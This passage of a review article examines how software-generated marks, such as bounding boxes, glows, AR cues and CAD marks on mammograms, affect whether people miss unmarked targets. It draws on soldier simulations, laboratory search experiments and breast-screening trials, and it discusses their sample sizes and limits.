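These recommendations are predictions based on basic research, not tests of such a display. If object-based accounts of attention are right, a moving box already groups with its target, so making the mark part of the target may help little and could make unmarked people harder to notice. Larkin and colleagues expect some trade-off between responding to marked targets and detecting unmarked ones, and recommend testing displays with both unmarked targets and false marks.

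They took the idea of soft highlighting from *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016). In the first of its seven experiments, 25 people recruited online had 15 seconds to find the ten 2s in a grid of 100 handwritten digits. A simulated classifier gave each digit a probability of being a 2, and the display drew likely digits dark and unlikely ones faint. Highlighting seemed to help even when the classifier's error rate was about 36 percent. People then took 10.7 seconds to find eight of the 2s, compared with 11.4 seconds without highlighting. But they were not reliably faster at finding the first five, and Kneusel and Mozer warn that they had searched the data in several ways for an effect. Across all seven experiments, which included natural images and a real neural network, they report that soft highlights improved performance more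 than boxes did.

In the digit experiments, soft highlighting also made everything the classifier rejected harder to see. That works well when people are looking only for 2s. But a classifier that had not learned to recognize an unusual threat would probably give it a low score, and the display would fade it into the background. The glow that Larkin and colleagues propose leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so it should avoid this danger, but it may also lose some of the benefit of soft highlighting.

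### Forty soldiers guarding an entrance

In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony, Okano and colleagues (2022) compared a bounding box with a soft highlight in a more military task. They analyzed data from 40 male active-duty soldiers, who wore a virtual-reality headset and guarded an entrance. On each trial, a figure in uniform appeared 50 or 100 meters away and walked toward them. Before the figure crossed a red line, the soldiers had to shoot it or let it pass.

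Only the camouflage showed whether the figure was a friend or an enemy. The experimenters blended a friendly pattern with an enemy one, so that each uniform was 100, 65 or 51 percent friendly or enemy. The soldiers also watched four windows, 12 to 31 degrees of visual angle away, and pressed a button when a civilian appeared in one of them. On half of the trials, the civilian appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure, so that nobody could do well just by scanning the windows. On the other half, the civilian appeared at a random time.

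Each soldier completed 24 trials with yellow boxes, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no marks. Another 15 civilians walked around the scene, and in the two conditions with marks, each had a one-in-three chance of being falsely marked. A soldier typically saw three or four false marks at a time along with the correct one, so only 20 to 25 percent of the marks in view were on the right person. The experimenters told the soldiers to ignore marked civilians. The civilian in the window was presumably unmarked, because the experimenters mention false marks only on the people walking around.

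The marks did not make the soldiers better at telling friend from enemy. Across all three displays, they were wrong on 6.6 percent of trials with unblended camouflage, 12.2 percent with the 65 percent blend and 50 percent with the 51 percent blend, which is no better than guessing. They mistook friends for enemies about twice as often as they mistook enemies for friends. The marks also did not help them spot the approaching figure sooner, since they usually looked at it within a second of it appearing, with or without a mark.

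Boxes delayed the decision slightly. The figure was 25 meters away on average when soldiers decided with a box, compared with 27.7 meters with no marks and 27.3 meters with the soft highlight. The figure walked the 2.7 meters separating the box and no-mark averages in less than a second. Gardony and colleagues consider the effect slight and do not explain it. Soldiers may have spent a moment on the box itself, as expected from the argument about separate shapes, but the eye-tracking results do not show that they looked at the figure for a larger share of the time when it had a box.

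The soldiers reported the window civilian 87.5 percent of the time and looked directly at the civilian 58 percent of the time. Neither rate differed significantly between the displays. The table gives the rates for the two kinds of appearance.

| Window civilian | Appeared at a random time | Appeared while the soldier looked at the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, all displays | 89% | 86% |
| Reported, soft highlight | 90% | 81% |
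| Looked at, all displays | 61% | 56% |

Gardony and colleagues give separate report rates only for the soft highlight, and they don't separate the looking rates by display. If the three displays contributed equal numbers of trials, the other two must together have had an average report rate of 88 or 89 percent for both kinds of appearance. So there is no sign that soldiers looking at a boxed figure missed more civilians.

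The soft highlight was the least popular display. Soldiers rated their frustration at 45 out of 100 with it, 38.3 with the box and 36.2 with no marks. Only the difference between the soft highlight and no marks was significant. The soldiers who were most frustrated with the soft highlight also made more errors with it, though the errors could have caused the frustration. Ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ between the displays.

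Several soldiers said the soft highlight was uncomfortable to look at. The experimenters had made it grainy to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and its width changed slightly every quarter of a second, which may have made it flicker. Soldiers also spent more of their time looking at the roads, buildings and sky when the figure had a soft highlight. Gardony and colleagues suggest the soldiers were avoiding the discomfort.

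This did not fairly test what Larkin and colleagues had recommended. The glow did not indicate threat or certainty, and a false mark on a civilian looked the same as a correct one on the approaching figure. Its flicker was also close to the distracting changes they had warned against. The results are evidence against this particular highlight, and they show that the hardware could easily spoil a better one.

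### Why the boxes did little harm

The study found no loss of attention, and a shortage of data, which is common in this research, is unlikely to be the reason. After exclusions, the civilian probably appeared in about 17 trials per display for each soldier, or nearly 700 per display across all soldiers. If those trials were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference between two displays would extend only about three or four percentage points either way. A 19-point drop, like the one in the nuclear-device experiment, would have been obvious.

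The design is a bigger limitation. The soldiers knew that a civilian might appear in one of four windows, and one did on about 80 percent of trials. Their task included reporting the civilian, who kept moving after appearing. According to the model of visual scanning that combines expectancy and value, the soldiers had good reason to watch the windows, and they spent 21 percent of their time doing so. The nuclear device and the jetliner in Long's experiment were much rarer. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that their civilian may have been too predictable.

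They also point out that detection was close to perfect. This would matter if they had wanted to show that boxes improved detection, but a rate of 87.5 percent could still fall a long way. The more serious concern is that the civilian was too easy to notice. Soldiers who never looked directly at the civilian still reported the appearance 72 percent of the time. Someone can concentrate hard on a boxed figure and still notice movement in a window, especially when waiting for it. A motionless person among rubble might be much easier to miss.

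The boxes also didn't shorten the soldiers' search, because the figure at the guarded entrance could appear in only four places and soldiers found it almost immediately without help. In the nuclear-device experiment, the arrow did shorten the search, which may have left scouts too little time to find the device. The boxes therefore had little chance of making soldiers miss anything. Gardony and colleagues recognize that the many false marks may also have kept soldiers from relying on the boxes.

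The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about an operator who already has a target in view and must identify it while watching a few known places. It is much weaker evidence about someone searching a wide scene, and it did not include a threat that appears once without warning.

The only hint of tunneling came from the soft highlight, which designers had hoped would reduce it. Soldiers looking at the softly highlighted figure reported 81 percent of the civilians who appeared at that moment, compared with 90 percent of those who appeared at a random time. The statistical interaction for this comparison was borderline (p = .05) and one of many the researchers tested. The difference could easily be due to chance or to the flicker.

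### Adding an estimate of the threat

After this result, Gardony, Whitig and Okano kept the box and showed the software's uncertainty separately (*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, 2024). They recruited 36 active-duty soldiers for a similar task and analyzed data from 29, excluding the others because of discomfort, very poor performance, incomplete data or drowsiness.

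The soldiers saw a plain box, a box with a horizontal bar above it, or a box with a row of ten dots above it. The bar and the dots filled to show the software's estimate of the threat, from certainly friendly (empty) to certainly hostile (full). An estimate of 75 percent filled three-quarters of the bar or, after rounding, eight of the ten dots. The researchers chose dots because many people understand "eight out of ten" more easily than a percentage. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. Boxes also appeared on some civilians, but without an estimate.

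The experimenters wanted faster and more realistic decisions, so they awarded points and introduced a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. The average response time was 3.3 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds in the earlier experiment. Soldiers misjudged 27 percent of the figures in unblended camouflage, compared with 6.6 percent before. The soldiers and the distances also differed between the experiments, but the rush to decide is probably the main reason for the higher error rate.

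Gardony and colleagues predicted that the estimates would reduce errors and that the dots would work best. There was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the estimates may have changed which errors the soldiers made. The table shows the error rate for each kind of judgment when the camouflage was unblended.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" judgments that were wrong | "Friendly" judgments that were wrong |
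|---|---|---|
| 50 m, box alone | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m, box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m, box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m, box alone | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m, box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m, box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With a box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, so they were usually right when they did. With the bar or the dots, they were not cautious in this way about figures that started far away. Gardony, Whitig and Okano take this as a sign that soldiers trust the software more when they cannot see the target well.

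The software's estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away, and soldiers typically decided within a few seconds, so they may have relied on it most when it was least reliable. Some extra trust would be sensible if the software could identify the figure better than the soldier. The share of "enemy" judgments that were wrong roughly doubled, and in this task each such error means shooting a friendly soldier.

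The size of that increase is very uncertain. For figures that started far away, the plausible ranges for wrong "enemy" judgments were 6 to 34 percent with the box alone and 20 to 47 percent with the dots, which overlap considerably. The published range for the bar is evidently a misprint, because it does not include the bar's average. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" judgments for each display but report no direct test of whether the added estimates made "enemy" judgments less accurate.

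The soldiers still had to watch the windows, and this time the civilian stayed still after appearing. That should have made the task a better test of attention, but the article reports no results for the civilian. It is still unknown whether an estimate above a box makes soldiers more likely to miss something elsewhere.

### Boxes around every item

Soldiers had little trouble finding the figure in either experiment. The hard part was judging its camouflage, and a box may not help much with that. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman examined how boxes affect people's eye movements when the boxes don't indicate which item is the target.

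Students looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy gray background. Each display had 24 letters, and half of the displays included a T. On some trials, each letter had a yellow square around it. The squares showed where the letters were but not which one was the T. Two experiments tested 20 students each, and the analysis of the second left out two students who performed poorly. Both experiments followed earlier online ones, described in *Stepping into the Same River Twice*, in which marking every item had reduced errors.

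The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest targets, which differed from the background by 15 steps on a 256-step gray scale. They made no reliable difference for targets with a contrast of 45 steps or more. In the second experiment, they made people slower to find these clearer targets, probably because the boxes led them to check faint letters they would otherwise have skipped. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) summarize the same experiments in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* and add that boxes affected neither speed nor accuracy when there was no T to find.

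Boxes could have reduced misses by leading people to look at letters they would otherwise have overlooked, or by helping them recognize a letter once they were looking at it. Eye tracking can help separate these two effects because it distinguishes search errors, in which a person never looks at the target, from recognition errors, in which they look at it briefly and move on.

With boxes, people's gaze landed closer to the letters, especially the faint ones. When they missed a faint T, they had usually looked near it, whereas without boxes they usually had not. The boxes therefore seem to have prevented search errors but not recognition errors. Li and colleagues conclude that boxes guide attention to items but do not improve how people process them.

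However, people's eyes rested on each spot for less time when there were boxes. The boxes might have made the letters easier to recognize, or people might have moved on sooner because the next box had already shown them where to look. The evidence for better guidance is stronger, but it does not rule out a small improvement in recognition.

The experimenters showed every display twice to find out whether people missed the same targets again. If misses were purely random, then:

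chance of missing a target twice = (chance of missing it the first time) × (chance of missing it the second time)

Someone who randomly missed 20 percent of targets on each viewing would miss only 4 percent of them twice. People missed more targets twice than random misses would predict, which means that some targets were persistently hard for them to find. Most of the errors that the boxes prevented in the second experiment were persistent ones. An operator who watches the same video again should catch many random misses, but might need a box to find a person who blends into the background.

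Larkin and colleagues propose putting a glow on everyone the software detects, which is similar to boxing every letter. This might help soldiers find people who are hard to see, though they would still have to judge for themselves whether someone was a threat. However, Li and colleagues' computer had the location of every letter, so it never left one letter unmarked while boxing the others. Real software has to detect a faint person before it can mark them. If it fails, that person may be the only one unmarked, and could be even easier to miss because the marks draw the operator's eyes to everyone else.

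## A single rare threat in a simulated overwatch task

The soldiers guarding an entrance had good reason to keep checking the four windows, because they knew a civilian would probably appear in one of them. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University in Australia, studied a threat that might appear only once. People played a video game that simulated military overwatch, the job of watching over an area to protect others, and had to click on any threat they saw. In some conditions the display cued the frequent threats, but it never cued a second, rare kind.

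Nicoll chose this arrangement because real search orders are often vague. Software that helps someone look for "any weapon" will recognize only some weapons, so the person has to search both for threats the software can mark and for threats it can't. Making the first search easier could free attention for the second or draw attention away from it.

Nicoll measured inattentional blindness as the share of rare threats that people missed. Nicoll's players were told to click on every threat, so a player who missed the rare one had failed at the task. Viewers of the gorilla video, by contrast, had no reason to report a gorilla.

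### Three versions of the game

In Experiment 1, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and each person did equal numbers of trials with and without cues. The cues always marked real threats. People did better on the frequent threats when cues marked them. They also tended to miss more of the rare threats on trials with cues, but this was only a trend. Eye tracking showed sizable differences in attention to the cued characters, so the cues did change where people looked.

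In Experiment 2, the rare threat appeared once for each participant. One group had no cues, one had informative cues, and one had uninformative cues that did not help identify threats. Inattentional blindness was more common in both groups with cues than in the group without them. The two kinds of cue produced different patterns of attention, which suggests that they caused misses in different ways.

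Experiment 3 repeated this design as closely as possible in virtual reality. The informative cues had much the same effect as before, but people with uninformative cues now performed more like people with no cues. Nicoll describes the results for informative cues as a close replication of both earlier experiments. Experiment 1 had produced only a trend, so the effect was in the same direction in all three experiments but not necessarily of the same size.

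### One surprise or many

After meeting a rare threat once, people can start looking for the next one, as pilots seem to have done in the pooled flight-simulator studies. This could explain why Nicoll found a clearer effect in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1.

However, Nicoll changed two things between those experiments. In the later one, the rare threat appeared once instead of repeatedly, and each person did trials either with cues or without them, rather than both. People who alternate between the two might keep scanning the whole scene out of habit, even on trials with cues. Comparing only the first rare threat each person met in Experiment 1 would help show which change mattered, because it removes the practice with rare threats but keeps the mixture of trials.

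The drawback of a single surprise is that each person provides only one yes-or-no answer. To compare the miss rates of two groups, an experimenter needs approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true miss rates without and with a cue. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of reaching it.

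If the true rates are 28 and 47 percent, the rates observed among scouts in the nuclear-device experiment, the term in square brackets is 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.47 × 0.53, or about 0.45. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.19² gives 98 people per group, or 294 for a design with three groups like Nicoll's. The table shows how quickly the number grows as the difference shrinks. Its last row uses the miss rates from Warden's desktop experiment.

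| Miss rate without a cue | Miss rate with a cue | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 30 points | 40 |
| 28% | 47% | 19 points | 98 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 43.5% | 47.7% | 4.2 points | about 2,200 |

An experiment with 30 people per group would be likely to detect only a rise of about 35 points or more. It would also tend to exaggerate any effect it detected, because with miss rates near 50 percent, a difference has to reach about 25 points to be significant. A true effect of 19 points could therefore be significant only if chance made it look larger.

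Repeating the threat would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If each person faced ten rare threats with a cue in the scene and ten without, about ten people would be enough to detect the 19-point difference. This assumes that the cue affects everyone equally and that meeting one threat doesn't change how people look for the next. Repeating the threat is likely to violate the second assumption.

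An experimenter could get both real surprise and enough data by running a short version of the game online with several hundred people, each of whom meets the threat once. This would probably mean not recording brain activity, and perhaps not tracking eye movements precisely, since both usually require a laboratory visit.

### Guidance or clutter

Nicoll's uninformative cues help to separate two possible costs of marking a scene:

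cost of clutter = (miss rate with uninformative cues) − (miss rate with no cues)

extra cost of guidance = (miss rate with informative cues) − (miss rate with uninformative cues)

An experiment that compares only informative cues with no cues measures the combined effect of adding clutter and guiding attention. The distinction matters to designers because fainter or smaller marks might reduce clutter but would still guide attention to the marked objects.

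In Experiment 2, uninformative cues made people miss the rare threat more often, so clutter seems to account for at least part of the increase in misses from cueing. In virtual reality, most of the effect of clutter apparently disappeared, while the effect of informative cues remained. Nicoll concludes that informative cues cause tunneling, while irrelevant ones add clutter that may do harm, depending on the setting. The headset experiment by Kim and colleagues provides separate evidence about clutter, since walkers noticed less when more virtual content surrounded them.

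An uninformative cue may measure more than clutter, though. A mark that appears beside a character can attract a glance even if it means nothing, and people might try to use it until they learn that it doesn't help. Some of what the first formula counts as clutter could then be misplaced guidance.

The change between Experiments 2 and 3 also needs a direct test. Finding an effect in one experiment and little or none in another does not show that the effects differ, especially when each person gives only one answer. Suppose uninformative cues raised the miss rate from 28 to 47 percent on a screen and had no effect in virtual reality. By the same method as before, an experimenter would need about 186 people in each of four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The evidence that informative cues cause misses is stronger, because the effect was in the same direction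 in all three experiments.

### Looking at something without noticing it

Nicoll tracked people's eyes in all three experiments and, in the last two, also recorded the brain's electrical activity with scalp electrodes. Those two experiments used frequency tagging, in which each object on the screen flickers at its own rate and the visual parts of the brain respond at the same rate. The response to an object usually grows when the person attends to it, so the method can detect covert attention, which people direct without moving their eyes, as well as overt attention, which they direct by looking.

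Oren Griffiths, who supervised the thesis, points out in iTnews' *Defence paints up 'looked but didn't see' errors for augmented reality combatants* that people often look at a target without noticing it, so eye tracking alone would not be enough. Griffiths was also a university partner in an Australian defense project on augmented reality. DST Group (2019), the defense department's research arm, describes the project as using brain-based and eye-based measures together. It planned to use videos of combat, with and without cues, and then to test the effects of instructions and fatigue.

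Another Flinders study, *An Investigation of Inattentional Blindness Using Gaze and Frequency Tagging* (2023), found mixed results in two experiments that used a standard test of inattentional blindness with moving objects. People's brains responded to the flicker of the unexpected object, but this response did not distinguish those who noticed the object from those who didn't. Gaze did, but only in some conditions. In the first experiment, looking at the unexpected object had little to do with noticing it, as Griffiths would expect. In the second, which varied the contrast of the objects, people who looked at it generally noticed it and people who didn't look generally missed it.

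How useful an eye tracker would be as a warning system therefore depends on how often operators in a given task notice what they look at. Software could alert them to parts of the picture they haven't looked at, but it would record an area as checked even if they had looked at something there without noticing it. Frequency tagging didn't solve this problem in the study, and making everything in a live sensor picture flicker would be hard to justify anyway.

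### Hidden explosives in wide scenes

Warden repeated the uncued explosive device, much as Nicoll repeated the rare threat in Experiment 1. Warden's participants had studied pictures of the possible devices beforehand. Its three experiments differed mainly in the scene. In the first, 47 people searched photographs of open ground on a very wide desktop monitor. In the second, 33 people searched a virtual scene about 157 degrees wide through an augmented-reality headset that could show only 43 degrees at a time. In the third, 40 people moved along a dirt path in virtual reality with objects on both sides.

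The table shows how cues affected the search for the routine object. The times combine reliable and unreliable cues, while the error rates come from the half of each session in which one cue in six was wrong.

| Scene | Time without a cue | Time with a cue | Errors without a cue | Errors with a correct cue | Errors with a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop monitor | 5.0 s | 3.2 s | 13% | 3% | 25% |
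| Augmented-reality headset | 8.6 s | 4.5 s | 25% | 3% | 51% |
| Virtual reality | 13.2 s | 9.0 s | 48% | 13% | 58% |

Comparing wrong cues with correct ones, Warden concludes that people followed wrong cues most in virtual reality, where the scene was most realistic. Compared with no cue, however, a wrong cue added about 26 percentage points of error with the headset and only 10 to 12 points in the other two scenes. In virtual reality, people went wrong on almost half of the trials even without a cue, so the difficulty of the search may explain many of their errors with a wrong cue. The headset result fits another of Warden's suggestions, that people rely more on a cue when they can see only a small part of the scene and must turn their head to check it.

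The explosive device was hard to find whether or not the routine object had a cue. People missed it on 46 percent of trials on the desktop and 64 percent with the headset. In all three experiments they missed it slightly more often when the routine object had a cue, but none of the differences was significant. If cues had no effect, all three differences would still go in that direction one time in eight. Based on the pooled result, a repeat of the same design would need about 415 people, instead of 119, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the size Warden observed.

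The largest hint of tunneling came from the cue that helped most, a line from the center of the display to the routine object. On the desktop, people missed the device about 11 percentage points more often with the line than with no cue (p = .067; confidence interval from 1 point fewer misses to 23 points more). But this was one of several comparisons, and Warden found no sign of the effect with the headset.

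The device's position may have hidden some of the harm from cueing. On the desktop, the device was always within seven inches of the routine object, on a screen almost four feet wide. In virtual reality, at most one other object separated the two. A cue to the routine object therefore also led people toward the device, which could offset any narrowing of attention. Consistent with this, people who found the device on the desktop or in virtual reality found it sooner when the routine object had a cue. A device on the far side of the scene would better test whether cues narrow attention.

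Warden also tried showing two cues at once, one for the general direction of the routine object and one for its exact position. With the headset, people found the object in 4.0 seconds using both cues, compared with 4.8 seconds using the exact cue alone, probably because the general cue showed them which way to turn. Showing both cues gave no added benefit on the desktop or in virtual reality. In the pooled data, people followed wrong cues slightly more often when there were two of them (p = .02), but they did not miss the device significantly more often with two cues than with none.

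In *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, Warden, Dawkins and Johnson (2025) tested the headset search again with 35 people from the University of Michigan. Reliable single cues shortened the search by 4.1 seconds and reduced errors by almost 19 percentage points. Two cues were better than one, especially when the object was outside the initial view.

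Their wrong cues pointed to an empty patch of ground, whereas those in the toy-block search by Warden and colleagues pointed to a look-alike. People still made more errors when the cues could be wrong, even though the wrong location held nothing they could mistake for the target. They may have given up or settled for another object. The researchers suggest that the cue narrowed attention around the place it pointed to. Misses of the explosive device would have been a good test of that idea, since the device appeared on about a sixth of the trials, but the article doesn't report them.

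Searchers have even more to overlook when the scene surrounds them. *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment* (Kelley, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) placed 19 people in a virtual courtyard of buildings with 70 windows and doorways. Ten of these held copies of the target person, and 20 held other people, some in similar clothes. The software cued one target at a time and moved on when the searcher had marked it. The table compares the three cues with an unaided search.

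| Cue | Time per target | Accuracy | Mental effort (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.93 s | 95.1% | 5.5 |
| Line to the target | 2.23 s | 99.5% | 3.4 |
| Flat wedge narrowing toward the target | 2.42 s | 97.4% | 5.1 |
| Three-dimensional arrow | 2.66 s | 99.1% | 4.5 |

The line was again the best cue. People using the arrow were not significantly faster than those with no cue, perhaps because an arrow seen end-on can seem to point either forward or backward.

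Cues also made people move less. Without one, they ducked, leaned and stepped sideways to see into windows that other buildings partly hid, and their heads traveled an average of 11.9 meters per search. With any of the cues, the average fell to between 7 and 8 meters. People turned their heads about as much with cues as without, but looked from fewer positions. This saves effort when the cues are complete, but if the software had missed someone behind a corner, people following its cues would have been less likely to move to where they could see that person.

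Kelley and colleagues didn't test this, because their cues marked every target and there was nothing else to find. A small change to their task would test it. Their searchers did not know how many targets there were and decided for themselves when to stop, so unlike the scouts' search, theirs did not end when they found one target. An experimenter could add one important person whom the software never cues, vary that person's distance from the cued targets, and record whether searchers who missed the person had moved to where they could see the window that person was in.

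## Radiologists and surgeons who work with marked images

The searchers in the virtual courtyard had nothing to find except what the software marked. Doctors have a more realistic task when they search real medical images on which software has marked suspected cancers, because some cancers have no mark. Biopsies and later diagnoses show which images contained a cancer, so researchers can count misses without planting targets. Cancer is also rare in screening, at about six cases per 1,000 women in one large German study. But the images stay still, and marked and unmarked tumors are usually the same kind of target, unlike a tank and a nuclear device.

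Experts can miss obvious things even on unmarked images. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 studies. In one, 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules in CT scans (stacks of X-ray slices through the body). Twenty of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, though more than half of the 20 had looked straight at it. In another study, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. Any harm from marks therefore adds to a miss rate that can already be high.

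### Targets and cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) ran the standard laboratory test in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious regions of a medical image. Across two experiments, 47 people without medical training searched for a target in cloudy visual noise while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Some searched images with marks on 75 percent of the targets and 10 percent of the distractors, and the others searched images without marks.

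In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where the target might be. They improved overall performance, but people missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets in searches without marks (t(22) = 7.02, p < .001), a large effect compared with the variation between observers. People with marks also examined a smaller share of the image (p < .005). In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was, and they did not improve overall performance. People again examined less of the image (p < .001) but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, so examining less of an image does not always mean missing more.

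*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without AI support. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the area within 2.5 degrees of where the radiologists' eyes paused fell from 11.1 to 9.5 percent of the breast (p = .004), while the time they spent looking at the cancer rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds.

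With the software, the radiologists' accuracy at telling cancers from normal images rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (p < .001), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They caught 87.2 percent of the cancers with it and 81.7 percent without it (p = .06). Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair for cancers in general. But, as in the tank experiment, an overall rate can improve even when people miss more of the unmarked targets.

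*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looked at the unmarked cancers separately. Ten readers from Britain's national breast-screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without software and again with it six weeks later. The software marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

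The median reader caught 71 percent of the 14 missed cancers unaided and 39 percent with the software (p = .002). Practice can't explain the drop, since it should have helped in the second round. The 32-point drop is larger than the scouts' 19-point drop, and the readers were experienced professionals looking for a single kind of target.

On these cancers, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it, a drop of only about 6 percent, while detection fell by almost half. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib, who attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But because eye movements changed so little, readers may instead have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

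The cases with false marks support that explanation. Readers wrongly judged 79 percent of these women to need further tests when working without the software, compared with 61 percent when using it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on this mammogram without the software, but only two did with the software. Readers may have found the low scores reassuring, or become more reluctant to call any woman back. Either would also make them miss more cancers, even if their attention had not narrowed.

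When the software failed to mark a cancer, it could have marked nothing or marked the wrong place, and the 39 percent figure does not distinguish between these cases. A reader who misses a cancer in an unmarked image may be showing automation bias, while a mark in the wrong place could also draw attention away from the cancer. The software came from one company, and the readers had little experience with it. They might learn its weaknesses with practice.

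*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a small study of chest X-rays, found a different change in gaze when radiologists saw bounding boxes from the start of their reading. They reached the abnormality sooner and looked at it for longer, as people usually do with cues, but they also took longer overall and covered more of the lungs. Boxes evidently don't always narrow a search, perhaps because readers who have to check several marks in different places see more of the image on the way.

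### Stopping after the first finding

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for missing a second abnormality after finding the first. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, trace more than 50 years of research on it. Researchers originally thought that readers stop early because they have found what they were looking for. A mark that quickly leads a reader to one abnormality could have the same result, much as the scouts may have reported the cued tank before they had time to find the device.

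Researchers have two other main explanations. Finding one abnormality may make people look for more of the same kind and overlook a different kind. Or keeping the first finding in mind may use up some of the mental capacity needed to recognize another.

The older evidence for early stopping is mixed. In one study, radiologists missed more natural abnormalities on chest X-rays when the experimenters had added an obvious artificial nodule, but they spent as long on the images with the nodule as on those without it. The search for other abnormalities can be shorter even when the total time is the same, because examining the first finding takes time. In a later CT study by the same group, the total time barely changed, but readers spent an average of 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, where a second abnormality could be.

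Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, avoided this problem by subtracting the time people spent reporting each find. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each experimental scene had one version with an easy face, one with a hard face, and one with both. The 60 people in the main experiment clicked on every face they found, classified it as happy or angry, and kept searching until they chose to stop. The limit of 30 minutes for 60 scenes was meant to imitate the time pressure on radiologists.

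People missed the hard face more often when the scene also contained an easy one. They also ended their search early after finding the easy face, and those who stopped earliest showed the largest increase in misses. A smaller group of working radiologists showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that stopping early causes a substantial part of the increase, although the link between search time and misses comes from comparing different people. Making some participants keep searching for a fixed time would test this more directly.

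None of these faces had marks. People find an easy face quickly, as they do a cued target, but a mark also shows the software's assessment, which might make the reader more or less inclined to keep searching.

### Results from large screening trials

How much readers must gain on marked cancers to make up for missing more of the unmarked ones depends on how many the software marks. If *s* is the share of cancers that it marks, then:

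change in detection = *s* × (gain on marked cancers) − (1 − *s*) × (loss on unmarked cancers)

In the study by Taib and colleagues, the software marked 65 percent of the cancers. With a 32-point loss in detection of the unmarked cancers, readers would have to catch about 17 percentage points more of the marked ones to keep the overall detection rate the same. If the software marked 90 percent, a gain of 3.6 points would offset the same loss.

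Overall results from recent trials are good. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. With AI, screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it (p = .031), and the rate of false alarms was the same. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to earlier reports summarized in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*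 (2026).

Interval cancers are the right measure of harm because they will include many of the cancers that readers miss. The trial found no increase in them with AI, but the ratio between the groups was uncertain (0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18). By the published rates, screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (roughly 338 compared with 262), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The fall in interval cancers is better evidence that readers missed fewer important cancers than the rise in the number found, but chance could easily explain it.

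The trial also can't isolate the effect of the marks. According to Lund University, which ran it, the software both marked suspicious findings and decided whether one or two radiologists would read each case. Low-risk cases lost the second reader they would normally have had, which should itself increase misses among the cancers the software overlooked. Interval cancers still did not rise, which is reassuring about the whole system but not necessarily about the marks.

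*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides some data on the cancers that the software overlooked. The PRAIM study it describes covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. More than half of that gain was in cancers still confined to the milk ducts. The study was not randomized, because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer.

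The software assessed every woman's images but showed its results only in the AI viewer. It tagged more than half of the cases as normal. The table uses the study's raw counts to compare those cases with and without the viewer.

| Per 1,000 cases tagged normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled for more tests | 12.3 | 10.8 |
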